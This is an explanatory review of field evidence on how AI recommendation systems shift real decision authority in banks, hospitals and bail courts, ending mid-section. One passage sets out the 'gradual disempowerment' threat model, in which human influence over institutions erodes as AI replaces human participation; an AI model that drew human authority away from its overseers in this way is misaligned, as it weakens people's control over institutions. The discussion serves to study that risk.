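# How AI adoption shifts decision rights within organizations: the field evidence

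## What decision rights are and how a recommendation system can move them

A decision right is the recognized power to settle a question for an organization, such as whether to hire an applicant, grant a loan, treat a patient or release a defendant before trial. Organizations assign these rights through job descriptions, contracts and law. Many now give the person who holds the right an algorithmic recommendation, and some have begun to let AI systems do parts of the work. The person usually keeps the right but may no longer determine the outcome. Researchers have studied this possibility in courts, hiring, lending, medicine, retail and logistics.

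### One loan, from score to signature

In an invented case, a courier asks a bank for 20,000 dollars to buy a van. A clerk enters her income, debts and payment history, and a statistical model estimates an 8 percent chance that she will default. The bank's software compares that figure with a cut-off of 6 percent and displays "decline". The loan officer has talked to the courier and knows that she signed a two-year contract with a pharmacy chain last week, which is not in the data. He marks the application for approval. Under the bank's rules, an approval that goes against the software's recommendation is sent to a credit manager, who reads the officer's note and signs. A year later, the bank reviews how the loan has performed.

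Only the manager signed, but many people could have changed the result. The clerk could have recorded the courier's income differently. The data scientists could have trained the model to estimate the money lost on a loan instead of the chance of default. Whoever chose the cut-off could have set it at 9 percent, and the courier would have passed without anyone's help. The screen's designers could have shown the 8 percent and left out the word "decline". The officer could have skipped the conversation, or had it and followed the screen's recommendation anyway. The people who wrote the rule about exceptions could have given the officer the final decision, and the manager could have refused. The review came too late to affect this loan, but it may affect later ones by moving the cut-off or making the officer more cautious.

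The 8 percent is a prediction, a model's estimate of an outcome. "Decline" is a recommendation, an action proposed to the decision-maker. The software produces it by applying a rule to the prediction. The 6 percent is the threshold, the score at which the recommended action changes. The officer's knowledge of the pharmacy contract is private information, meaning that he has it and the model does not. The bank's approval is an override, a decision that departs from the recommendation. The override rate is the share of recommendations that people override. The denominator can be all recommendations or only the "declines", and the two rates can be very different. The rule that sent the file upward is an escalation rule.

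A recommendation depends on what each outcome is worth as well as on a prediction, so the same prediction can lead to different recommendations. Suppose the bank earns 1,200 dollars if the courier repays and loses 18,800 if she defaults. Lending breaks even at the chance of default p for which (1 − p) × 1,200 = p × 18,800, which gives p = 0.06. A predicted 8 percent chance of default therefore yields "decline". Now suppose the bank takes the van as security and expects to recover 8,000 dollars from it. A default then costs 10,800, the break-even chance rises to 10 percent, and the same 8 percent prediction yields "approve". In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb call determining what each outcome is worth "judgment". They treat it as thinking that takes effort, and better prediction does not remove the need for it. A threshold contains a judgment that somebody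 made, perhaps years ago and perhaps in another company.

### Formal and real authority

Most later work on this subject borrows its vocabulary from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide, as assigned by rules, contracts or law. Real authority is effective control over what the organization decides. Someone without formal authority can hold real authority by being better informed. In the model, a superior can always reverse a subordinate's proposal. If she has studied the matter, she picks the option she prefers. If she hasn't, and their interests overlap enough, she does best to approve the proposal, because it is worth something to her too and an alternative picked blindly would probably be worse. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping and treat it as a rational response to ignorance.

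The credit manager has formal authority over every file. If she learns enough to judge 30 percent of them, and the officer independently learns enough to judge 80 percent, she decides 30 percent of cases on her own knowledge. In another 56 percent (0.7 × 0.8), she approves his proposal because she lacks the information to challenge it. In the remaining 14 percent, neither knows enough, and the bank does nothing.

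The gap widens when a superior has too many subordinates to spend much time on each proposal, or when an urgent decision leaves little room to investigate. Aghion and Tirole mention outside members of a thesis jury who wait for the document before getting involved and then have little choice but to pass it. The superior gains something in return for her loss of control, because a subordinate who expects less interference works harder to find good proposals. Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse his decision afterwards, though reversal brings some loss of its own. She will then intervene only where the damage from the decision exceeds that loss, so a right to overrule after the fact is weaker than a right to approve in advance.

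Part of Aghion and Tirole's argument applies to software even if it lacks the career and preferences of their human subordinate, because rubber-stamping requires only that the person with the final say knows less than the source of the proposal and trusts it well enough. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) extends this point to language models, which can acquire real authority by drafting managers' options and framing the trade-offs, even while the managers keep the sign-off. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, suggest that machine outputs can also gain authority through delegation and organizational rules, a possibility they put forward for empirical study. An officer who must write a page of justification for every override may follow the system's recommendation even when he knows more than the model does.

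Authority also comes in degrees. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models an organization's action as a weighted average of the AI system's recommendation and that of an independently validated process. If the AI system proposes a credit line of 20,000 dollars, the validated process proposes 12,000 and the AI system's weight is one quarter, the bank grants 14,000. The formula suits amounts better than yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release a defendant, because the outcome can't fall between the two recommendations. For those decisions, the degree of authority can be seen over many cases in how often the outcome follows each source when the two disagree.

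### Where a recommendation sits in a decision

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, divided the decision process into four steps: initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals to carry out), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring decision-makers' performance and rewarding them accordingly). They call initiation and implementation decision management, and ratification and monitoring decision control. They hypothesize that where decision-makers do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions, as in a large bank, the organizations that survive assign management and control to different people, so the officer who proposes a decision is not the one who approves and checks it.

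A recommendation system starts out in initiation, because it generates a proposal. The bank can extend its role to ratification without changing the model, by letting every application that scores under 6 percent through without a signature. If an AI agent (a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps toward a goal) also writes the contract and releases the money, it has taken over implementation. The change is easiest to miss in monitoring. If the annual review counts each of the officer's overrides as an error to explain, the same score is used both to propose the loan and to judge the person who is supposed to check the proposal. The separation Fama and Jensen describe is then largely gone, although the organization chart has not changed.

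### Why a firm might leave the decision with a weaker decision-maker

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) show why it may be a mistake for a firm to give an AI system the final say, even when the system is better at the decision. They adapt Aghion and Tirole's model so that the firm must choose whether a human agent or an AI system holds final authority.

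Read their "projects" as different ways of writing the courier's loan, with refusal worth zero. One version is best for the bank: it is worth B to the bank and βb to the officer. Another is the officer's favorite, worth b to him and αB to the bank. The numbers α and β lie between 0 and 1 and measure how closely the two sides' interests agree. With probability E the machine identifies what every version is worth and selects the bank's best. With probability e the officer finds out too, at a cost in effort that he chooses, and he selects his own favorite. Whichever of them has the final say falls back on the other's finding when its own search fails. The bank therefore expects

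- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the officer has the final say, and
- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the machine has it.

The officer's effort depends on who has the final say. An extra unit of success in his search brings him (1 − βE)b if he has it, but only (1 − E)b if the machine does, because then his finding counts only when the machine has found nothing. Since β is at most 1, he never works harder when the machine has the final say, and he usually works less. Athey and her co-authors warn of people who "fall asleep at the wheel".

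For example, let B = 100, α = 0.9, β = 0.5, b = 0.5 and E = 0.6, and let the officer's cost of effort be e²/2. If the machine has the final say, the officer's search succeeds 20 percent of the time and the bank's expected payoff is 67.2. If the officer has the final say but his effort stays the same, the payoff falls to 66, because his slightly worse choice displaces the machine's whenever both have found the answer. But having the final say leads him to search harder, so he succeeds 35 percent of the time and the payoff rises to 70.5. The bank therefore gains by leaving the decision to the officer, even though he finds the answer far less often than the machine and picks a somewhat worse loan when he does. With these numbers, the machine should take over only once its own success rate reaches 87.5 percent.

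The model also implies that a better machine can make the firm worse off. If the officer's stake is doubled to b = 1 and he has no machine, he investigates everything and the bank expects 90. With a machine that succeeds 60 percent of the time, he puts in less effort, and the bank expects only 81 even though he still has the final say. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sensibly choose "unreliable" AI, which is less accurate than the technology allows, to keep people working. It may even choose "antagonistic" AI, which is biased toward options its staff dislike, so that they work harder to avoid its choices. Their scheme also includes two more familiar types, "replacement" AI, which has the final say, and "augmentation" AI, which advises a person who has it. In both cases, the firm wants the best system it can get.

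All of this is theory, and some of its assumptions favor the human. An officer whose search succeeds knows exactly what each loan is worth, so the model leaves out confident hunches that are wrong. The machine in the basic version either finds the answer or returns nothing, whereas a real credit model scores every applicant, including those it gets badly wrong. The model does establish that a test of who predicts better, with each side's information held fixed, cannot by itself settle who should decide. The answer also depends on whether people with discretion gather more information, and whether the gain outweighs the harm from the decisions they get wrong. Evidence on the allocation of authority is scarce in at least one neighboring literature. In *From Automation to Augmentation*, Espinal Maya (2026) reviewed 120 papers on technology and human-centered work and found only 14 that directly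 addressed it.

### The claim that organizational agency is drifting

The drift of organizational agency refers to the claim that an organization's actions come to depend more on its AI systems and less on its members' judgment. The claim draws on two bodies of work, one about what organizations are and one about how AI may change them.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an organization can be an agent. On their account, which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that motivate it, and a capacity to act on both. A bank plausibly qualifies because it keeps estimates of its borrowers, pursues profit within certain limits, and lends. List's later *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* adds that what the members do, under the organization's structure, determines what the group does.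 Members can carry out the group's acts, authorize them, or design the structure that produces them. When a bank adopts a recommendation system, the system's predictions become part of how the bank represents the world and its threshold becomes part of what motivates the bank, while members still sign the loan decisions.

The worry about direction comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states, as opposed to an abrupt takeover by AI. They argue that institutions have served human interests partly because they could not run without human participation, and that this constraint weakens as AI replaces human labor and thinking, even if no AI system seeks power. Their argument is about whole societies, and applying it to one bank or one court takes a further step. A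 critical paper, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), examines the mechanisms that such gradual scenarios propose and points to their shared assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence little by little.

Applied to a single organization, the claim can mean quite different things, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

Drift toward AI could mean that authority moves between people. The bank's officers used to decide on couriers' applications, and now the analysts who set the threshold do. The evidence for this would be a change in whose choices outcomes depend on. Before adoption, an applicant's chances depend on which officer gets the file. Afterwards, they depend much less on the officer and change whenever the analysts move the threshold. A revised signing policy would not be enough evidence, since it shows only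 who was given formal authority. In this sense, "drift toward AI" is a little misleading, because people still decide. The phrase is more accurate if those people work for a software vendor and the bank cannot question them.

A stronger meaning is that the system's output settles cases. If the screen had shown "approve" for the same courier, the bank would have approved, whatever the officer knew. Showing this requires evidence about the recommendation's influence, which is the difference between what people decided with it and what they would have decided without it. Frequent agreement between officer and screen does not show influence, because the officer might have reached the same answer alone. Strong influence in a single year does not show drift, which would require influence to grow over time or private information, such as the pharmacy contract, to count for less.

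The claim could also mean that the organization's aims change. For example, the bank might once have accepted somewhat higher losses to lend to new businesses, but no longer do so five years after adopting the model, even though no one with the authority to drop that policy chose to. To show this, a researcher would need to know the bank's actual trade-offs before and after adoption, rule out other causes such as a new chief executive or a worse economy, and trace the shift to the system. The evidence would be strongest if the shift persisted after members noticed it and tried to reverse it. A gap between the bank's conduct and its members' wishes would not be enough because, as List notes, a group can in extreme cases hold attitudes that none of its members share, even without software. Park provides evidence for a first step in such a shift. He compared versions of an open-weight language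 model from before and after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model toward chosen values, and found that the training changed which stakeholders the model's rankings favored. His experiments measured the model's advice, so finding out whether an organization that takes such advice ends up with different priorities would require studying the organization's own decisions.

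## Counting overrides, and what the count leaves out

An organization that wants to know who decides in practice can start with the override rate, which an analyst can calculate from the recommendations and decisions stored in its software. Hospitals have calculated override rates for medication alerts for years. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software checks the order against the patient's record and may display a warning, for instance that the patient is allergic to the drug or that her kidneys are too weak for the dose. The doctor can change the order or dismiss the warning, which counts as an override.

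In one large set of outpatient records, prescribers entered 2,004,069 medication orders, the software raised 157,483 alerts, and prescribers overrode 82,889 of them. That is 52.6 percent of the alerts but only 4.1 percent of the orders. The higher figure is the override rate when an alert appears. Dividing by all orders instead counts every order without an alert as a recommendation to go ahead, which the prescriber followed by doing nothing. Someone could quote the 4 percent to show that doctors trust the software, or the 53 percent to show that they don't.

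The numerator, the number of overrides, also needs a definition. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes physicians who accepted an alert and then entered the same prescription again. The study therefore counted an identical order for the same patient within 48 hours as an override. A count of dismissed warnings would have missed these cases.

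A pooled override rate hides differences between people. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 584 prescribers overrode 78.2 percent of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys. But 40 of them triggered almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5 percent of theirs, while the other 544 averaged 70 percent.

### Why doctors dismiss so many alerts

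A high override rate for medication alerts is often a sign that the alerts are poor rather than that doctors are firmly in charge. Reviewers checked patients' charts for 600 of the outpatient overrides and judged 53 percent of the overrides appropriate. The proportion ranged from 92 percent for allergy alerts to 12 percent for alerts about kidney function, yet prescribers had overridden the two types at almost the same rate, 77.4 and 78.0 percent respectively. The override rate therefore doesn't distinguish warnings that doctors were right to ignore from those they should have heeded.

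The pattern is similar on hospital wards. *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017) examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 73.3 percent of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60 percent of overrides were appropriate. The appropriate share was 98 percent for duplicate-drug alerts and 2.2 percent for kidney-related substitutions. The 73.3 percent covers only three types of alert, so the gap between it and the outpatient 52.6 percent does not show that ward doctors are more independent.

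The researchers who counted repeat orders also reviewed 382 cases from 20 alerts that physicians often overrode, and found only 7.3 percent of the cases clinically relevant. They had picked those alerts because they expected them to be weak, so the figure does not describe alerts in general. But it does show how a doctor could override nine in ten warnings simply because the warnings were bad. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which override rates ranged from 46.2 to 96.2 percent and the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 percent.

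Doctors who see many bad alerts may also start to dismiss good ones, a habit known as alert fatigue. The primary care practices in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had already screened out many unimportant warnings about drug interactions, but prescribers still accepted only 40 percent of the 24,849 that remained. Reviewers examined eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often and judged 68.2 percent appropriate. The other 158 overrides exposed patients to dangers such as irregular heart function and sharp falls in blood pressure.

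### From overrides to influence

A recommendation's influence can be measured as the share of decisions that match it when people see it, minus the share that would have matched if they had not seen it. The override rate would not show this influence even if every alert were relevant and every count consistent.

Two hypothetical tools each make 1,000 recommendations, and staff override 100 from each. Without the tools, staff would have made the same decision as tool A in 900 cases and as tool B in 600.

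| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Matches with the recommendation shown | 900 | 900 |
| Matches without it | 900 | 600 |
| Influence | 0 points | 30 points |
| Decisions changed | 0 to 200 | 300 to 500 |

Tool A may have changed no decisions, or it may have moved 100 toward its recommendation and 100 away from it, which would also give an influence of zero. Tool B changed at least 300 decisions, because matches rose from 600 to 900. It may have changed as many as 500, if it moved 400 toward its recommendation and 100 away. The measure is a net figure, so it gives only the minimum number of decisions a tool changed.

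Frequent agreement with an AI does not necessarily mean that people are deferring to it. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, radiologists in Singapore read mammograms with and without AI. They agreed with the AI in 81 to 84 percent of readings, but agreement was only slightly higher than before they saw its output. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, rose from 0.54 to 0.60 among junior residents and from 0.66 to 0.71 among consultants. Neither rise was statistically significant, though a small effect remains possible. The AI could have contributed more, since it was right in 560 of the 838 readings on which it and the junior residents differed.

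Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, found much more influence. Thirteen clinicians diagnosed 100 ear images alone, then diagnosed them again three months later with the AI's answers displayed. Their first diagnoses differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 cases, and in 395 of those they later gave the AI's answer. Agreement with the AI therefore rose by at most 30 percentage points, and by somewhat less if other diagnoses moved away from the AI's. The accuracy figures imply a rise of at least 23 points. With the AI's answers displayed, the clinicians were right about 1,171 times. The AI was wrong on five images, so at most 65 of those correct diagnoses can have contradicted it. At least 1,106 diagnoses therefore matched the AI's, up from 801 when the clinicians worked alone.

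Following the AI helped these clinicians. Junior residents went from 54.4 to 86.6 percent correct, and even professors of otology gained 11 points. However, the test favored the AI because the researchers had kept only images on which two experts agreed. The override rate again depends on the denominator. The clinicians rejected 21 percent of the recommendations that contradicted their original diagnosis, but only between 8 and 15 percent of all 1,300 recommendations.

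Few studies report both how often people disagree with an AI and how often they then change their decision. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a 2026 review, covers AI in tumor boards, the panels of specialists who decide a cancer patient's treatment. AI and board disagreed in 23.6 to 37.9 percent of cases, but only one study reported how often a board changed its recommendation after seeing the AI's. That board did so in about half of the disagreements, or 15 percent of all cases, and every change concerned follow-up therapy for one stage of colon cancer. Some of those changes may have come from discussing a hard case a second time rather than from the AI. Separating the two effects requires a comparison group that never sees the AI's recommendation, which researchers have looked for in bail courts.

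Agreement can also arise because the clinician's answer influenced the AI's. In a randomized trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, some clinicians saw an AI system's diagnoses before giving their own, while others gave theirs first and passed them to the system. In the 58 cases the researchers checked, the AI's output included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 3 percent of the time when it worked independently and 48 percent of the time when it had the clinician's list. A hospital that logged only whether the final diagnoses matched would have concluded that the AI had persuaded the doctors, even when it had received their diagnoses first.

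Interviewing clinicians gives another partial check. For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), clinicians talked through treatment decisions, such as whether to give a patient fluids, while looking at several kinds of AI output. When they agreed with the AI, they had most often reached the same plan already, and the AI made them more confident. More rarely, a clinician without a plan adopted the AI's. A log would record both as matches, though the AI supplied the decision only in the second case. People can't reliably identify what influenced them, so these interviews can suggest why the AI's influence is low or high but cannot measure it.

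### What radiologists do with a result they cannot explain

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, offer an explanation for why radiologists would pass over a tool that is often right, as in the mammography figures from Singapore. They spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital, and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had an AI tool with good published results. The radiologists formed a view before opening the tool's result, and in most of the observed cases the two differed.

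One tool drew a circle on a lung scan, another put a shape on a mammogram, and the third estimated the age of the bones in a child's hand. None of them gave reasons. Lebovitz and colleagues call this opacity, meaning that the user cannot find out why the tool produced a given result for a patient. In all three departments, radiologists became less sure of themselves when a result contradicted their judgment, but what they did next differed by department.

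The chest radiologists investigated by zooming in on the circle, scrolling through neighboring slices of the CT scan, changing the contrast and checking older scans to see whether the spot had grown. Lebovitz and colleagues call these steps "AI interrogation practices". They let a radiologist test the tool's conclusion against her own evidence, though they don't reveal its reasoning. The chest radiologists did this routinely and often changed their diagnoses. When the tool marked three spots that one radiologist had not, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings. Another delayed a report while she tried to get a broken AI service running again.

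The breast radiologists mostly glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. They had more than 100 patients a day and under three minutes for each, and years of marks on harmless tissue had convinced them that checking them was a waste of time. They did not use the tool to rule out disease either, and would still send a patient for a biopsy if an area worried them and the AI had not marked it.

Estimating bone age was the easiest of the three tasks, and the radiologists had looked forward to the tool. They normally compared one X-ray of the hand with a textbook that shows a standard image for each year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which were too precise to check against the textbook. When a radiologist disagreed with the tool, she could only look again at the same X-ray and textbook, and she rarely changed her mind. Software was available to highlight the parts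 of an X-ray behind the algorithm's estimate, but the hospital had not installed it.

The three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity alone does not explain whether a tool has influence. Lebovitz and colleagues point to whether the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how rich their other evidence was. Because the three departments differed in all of these, nobody can say which mattered most. The researchers also could not establish whether the dismissals did any harm without long-term patient outcomes. In a count of overrides, a chest radiologist who spends minutes testing a mark before rejecting it and a breast radiologist who quickly dismisses one each add one to the total.

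### Influence that does not improve the diagnosis

Taking an AI's result into account does not guarantee a better decision. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients. For each condition, the radiologist gave a probability that it was present and said whether to treat or follow up. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist saw an AI model's probabilities and whether she saw the clinical history, such as the referring doctor's notes and laboratory results. The model, first published in 2019, used only the image. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participants.

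When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved 18 percent closer to the AI's, but their diagnoses did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history cut their distance from the expert standard by 4 percent, so they could make use of information the AI did not have. AI assistance helped when the model's probability for a condition was near zero and did harm when it was in the middle of the range, and these effects offset each other on average.

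To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines evidence correctly. The comparison uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, on a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence simply add up:

log-odds after seeing the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds before)

A correct reasoner gives the AI's result and her own view a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own view. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's result should multiply those odds by four. She should arrive at 50 percent, but with the estimated weights she arrives at about 30 percent.

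Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make diagnoses worse. The radiologist still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, so any change the AI makes to her decision is an improvement. The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a clear shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60 percent, while the AI puts it at 30 and the average for such patients is 15. Because 30 percent is above average, she takes it as further evidence of disease and raises her estimate. But 30 percent may be low for an image with a shadow that clear, in which case she should have lowered her estimate. In 22.5 percent of assessments, ignoring this overlap pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's prediction made diagnoses in that group worse.

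Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, so the data do not support the rival explanation that they fear liability and will not rule out anything that they or the AI suspect. They also spent about 4 percent longer on a case when they had the AI's predictions, unlike the loan officer in Athey, Bryan and Gans's model, who searches less once a machine can find the answer.

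Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide which cases, given how radiologists behave. For most cases the best choice was the AI alone or the radiologist alone. Even where a missed diagnosis is very harmful, they calculated that radiologists should decide 51 percent of cases for one common lung finding, and in most of those the radiologist did better without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI's score would determine who decides each case, much as it does in some screening programs. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own evidence, far more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. This division of cases therefore depends on mistakes that training might correct, but the experiment did not test training. It also used past cases, so a wrong answer could not hurt anyone.

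In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025), examiners watched videos of patients with Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. AI raised their accuracy, but they still went against correct AI guidance in 16 percent of decisions.

### Agreement on the ward, and evidence that fails to correct a label

Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026), in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, studied a system that alerts hospitalists, the doctors who look after inpatients, when a patient has a high predicted risk of dying. The alert is meant to prompt a conversation about what care the patient wants. Hospitalists disagreed with 15.7 percent of the 1,830 alerts they answered over four years. Those who agreed did not necessarily go on to have the conversation. The figure also leaves out alerts that doctors ignored.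 They may have thought these alerts wrong or obvious, or been too busy to respond, so the share of all alerts that doctors rejected could be quite different.

The hospitalists' opinions added little to the prediction. Keeping only the alerts they agreed with identified the patients who would die within 30 days barely better than chance, and about as well as raising the model's threshold from 25 to 50 percent. Compared with the higher threshold, it caught more of the patients who died but also produced more false alarms. After agreeing with an alert, doctors were much more likely to record a conversation about care, refer the patient to palliative specialists or change the resuscitation instructions. Saleska and colleagues conclude that agreement was critical for prompting these steps. They adjusted for differences between patients, but a doctor who already planned the conversation would also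 be inclined to click "agree", even though the alert hadn't changed her plans.

Hospitals can also affect agreement through the way they monitor it. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026), a perspective article that draws on earlier research, describes hospitals that track override rates and clinicians who feel they must explain more when they ignore the AI than when they follow it. The override rate at such a hospital could fall even if the model has not improved and doctors do not find it more convincing. The influence measure would correctly register a change, since the decisions are different, but it would not show whether the prediction or the burden of explaining an override caused it.

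Two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) provide the strongest recent evidence that an AI's output can outweigh what doctors see for themselves. Doctors decided, one patient at a time, whether to give a new drug to 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labeled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the experiment with 105 doctors, 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label.

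The doctors gave the drug to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the "low sensitivity" patients. Since the two groups responded identically to the drug, the 33-point gap measures the labels' influence. An override count would have missed that influence, because a hospital that counted each treatment of a "low sensitivity" patient as an override would have recorded a rate of 56 percent and its doctors would have looked independent of the AI.

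Even after sixty outcomes, the doctors rated the drug as more effective for the patients labeled "highly sensitive." On a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for everyone, they rated it almost 70 for those patients and 51 for the "low sensitivity" ones. Neither their view of the AI's reliability nor their attitude toward AI in general detectably affected how often they gave the drug. In the other experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it more often to the "highly sensitive" group (78 percent versus 37 percent) and rated its effectiveness at 68 for that group and 47 for the rest.

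People often credit a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, so the AI label explains only the 20-point difference between those ratings, not the whole error. The setting was also artificial. The doctors had no medical history, no prior knowledge of the disease, and no information about whether the system had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system could have been a sensible way to choose treatments under those conditions. That defense is weaker for the ratings, because the doctors gave them after observing all 60 patients.

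## Comparing decisions with and without a recommendation: bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge or another court official decides on what terms the person can leave jail before trial. The decision often takes only a few minutes. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to come back, require money first, or in some cases refuse release. By law, the judge should set the mildest terms that will bring the defendant to court and keep the public safe. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which predicts misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) mostly from the defendant's criminal record. Some also give a recommendation, such as release without money bail. In all the courts discussed below, the judge holds the decision right and may override the recommendation.

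To measure how a recommendation influences bail decisions, researchers have to find or create two groups of similar cases, one decided with the recommendation and one without, because no judge decides the same case both ways.

### Kentucky's 2011 law

In early 2011, court officers in Kentucky scored defendants with a checklist, adding points for facts such as an earlier failure to appear or another pending case, for a total between 0 and 24. Within a day of the defendant's arrival in jail, the officer phoned a judge, described the case and could mention the risk level: low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). The judge did not hear the score. On June 8, 2011, the state's House Bill 463 added a recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. To override that recommendation, a judge only had to give the officer a reason, which could be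 as short as "flight risk". High-risk defendants got no recommendation.

The legislature was asking for a large change. About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing defendants without requiring money in only 32 percent of all cases. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls these decisions "lenient bail" and calculates that a threshold of 4 points, rather than 14, would have matched the judges' existing practice.

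Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the law, found that it changed bail decisions considerably but raised releases only a little. Bail decisions can change more than releases because a judge may drop the money requirement for someone who would have paid it and gone home anyway. After allowing for different trends in different regions, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention. She also found that the changes in bail decisions and releases eroded as judges returned to their old habits, which is evidence against the idea that reliance on a tool grows with time. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI in courts, mentions a similar decline in Virginia's sentencing courts.

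Stevenson measured the effect of the whole law, while Albright wanted to isolate the effect of the recommendation. This is usually impossible because courts tend to introduce scores and recommendations together. But Kentucky's judges already had access to the risk levels, so in most cases only the recommendation was new.

Her first comparison, called differences-in-differences, uses the high-risk cases to estimate what would have happened to the others without the law. She subtracts the change in the rate of lenient bail for high-risk cases from the change for low- and moderate-risk cases over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that applied to all defendants alike, such as pressure to empty crowded jails. In a dataset of about 131,000 cases, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent, an increase of about half.

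This method misleads if the two groups' outcomes were already diverging before the law. Albright found no sign of that, but she could check only the twelve weeks before the law because Kentucky had revised its scoring in March 2011. She also excluded offenses for which the same law required police to issue citations instead of making arrests, since that change would have altered which defendants reached a judge. Judges treated high-risk defendants almost exactly as before, which suggests that they did not read the absence of a recommendation as advice to be harsh. Such a reading would have exaggerated the estimated effect.

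The second comparison is between defendants with nearly identical scores. After the law took effect, judges received a recommendation of lenient bail for defendants with 13 points but not for those with 14. They granted lenient bail to 16 percent of defendants with 14 points, and the rate was 12.7 percentage points higher just below the cutoff. But judges also heard "moderate" instead of "high" for these defendants, who were less likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points attributable to the recommendation.

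The law also required the officer and the judge to discuss the risk level, which they could skip before. Some of the 6.2 points might therefore come from judges hearing a prediction that they had previously ignored. To find out how much, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

| Line | What changes there after the law | Jump before | Jump after | Difference |
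|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | Label, recommendation, share with felony convictions | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | Label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

At the lower line, the jump before the law was 80 percent of the jump after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. If so, the label's full effect at the upper line is at most 8.1 points (6.5 ÷ 0.8). Extending the label to the remaining fifth of cases would then account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points, leaving 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself. That is a 30 to 40 percent increase in lenient bail for these marginal cases. The real uncertainty is wider than this range, which treats each jump as known precisely even though the earlier jumps come from only twelve weeks of cases.

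In her other check, Albright looked at people facing misdemeanor charges who had no risk points, about 7 percent of cases. A judge learns nothing from hearing that such a defendant is low risk, but the share of this group given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

### Why judges followed a recommendation that told them little

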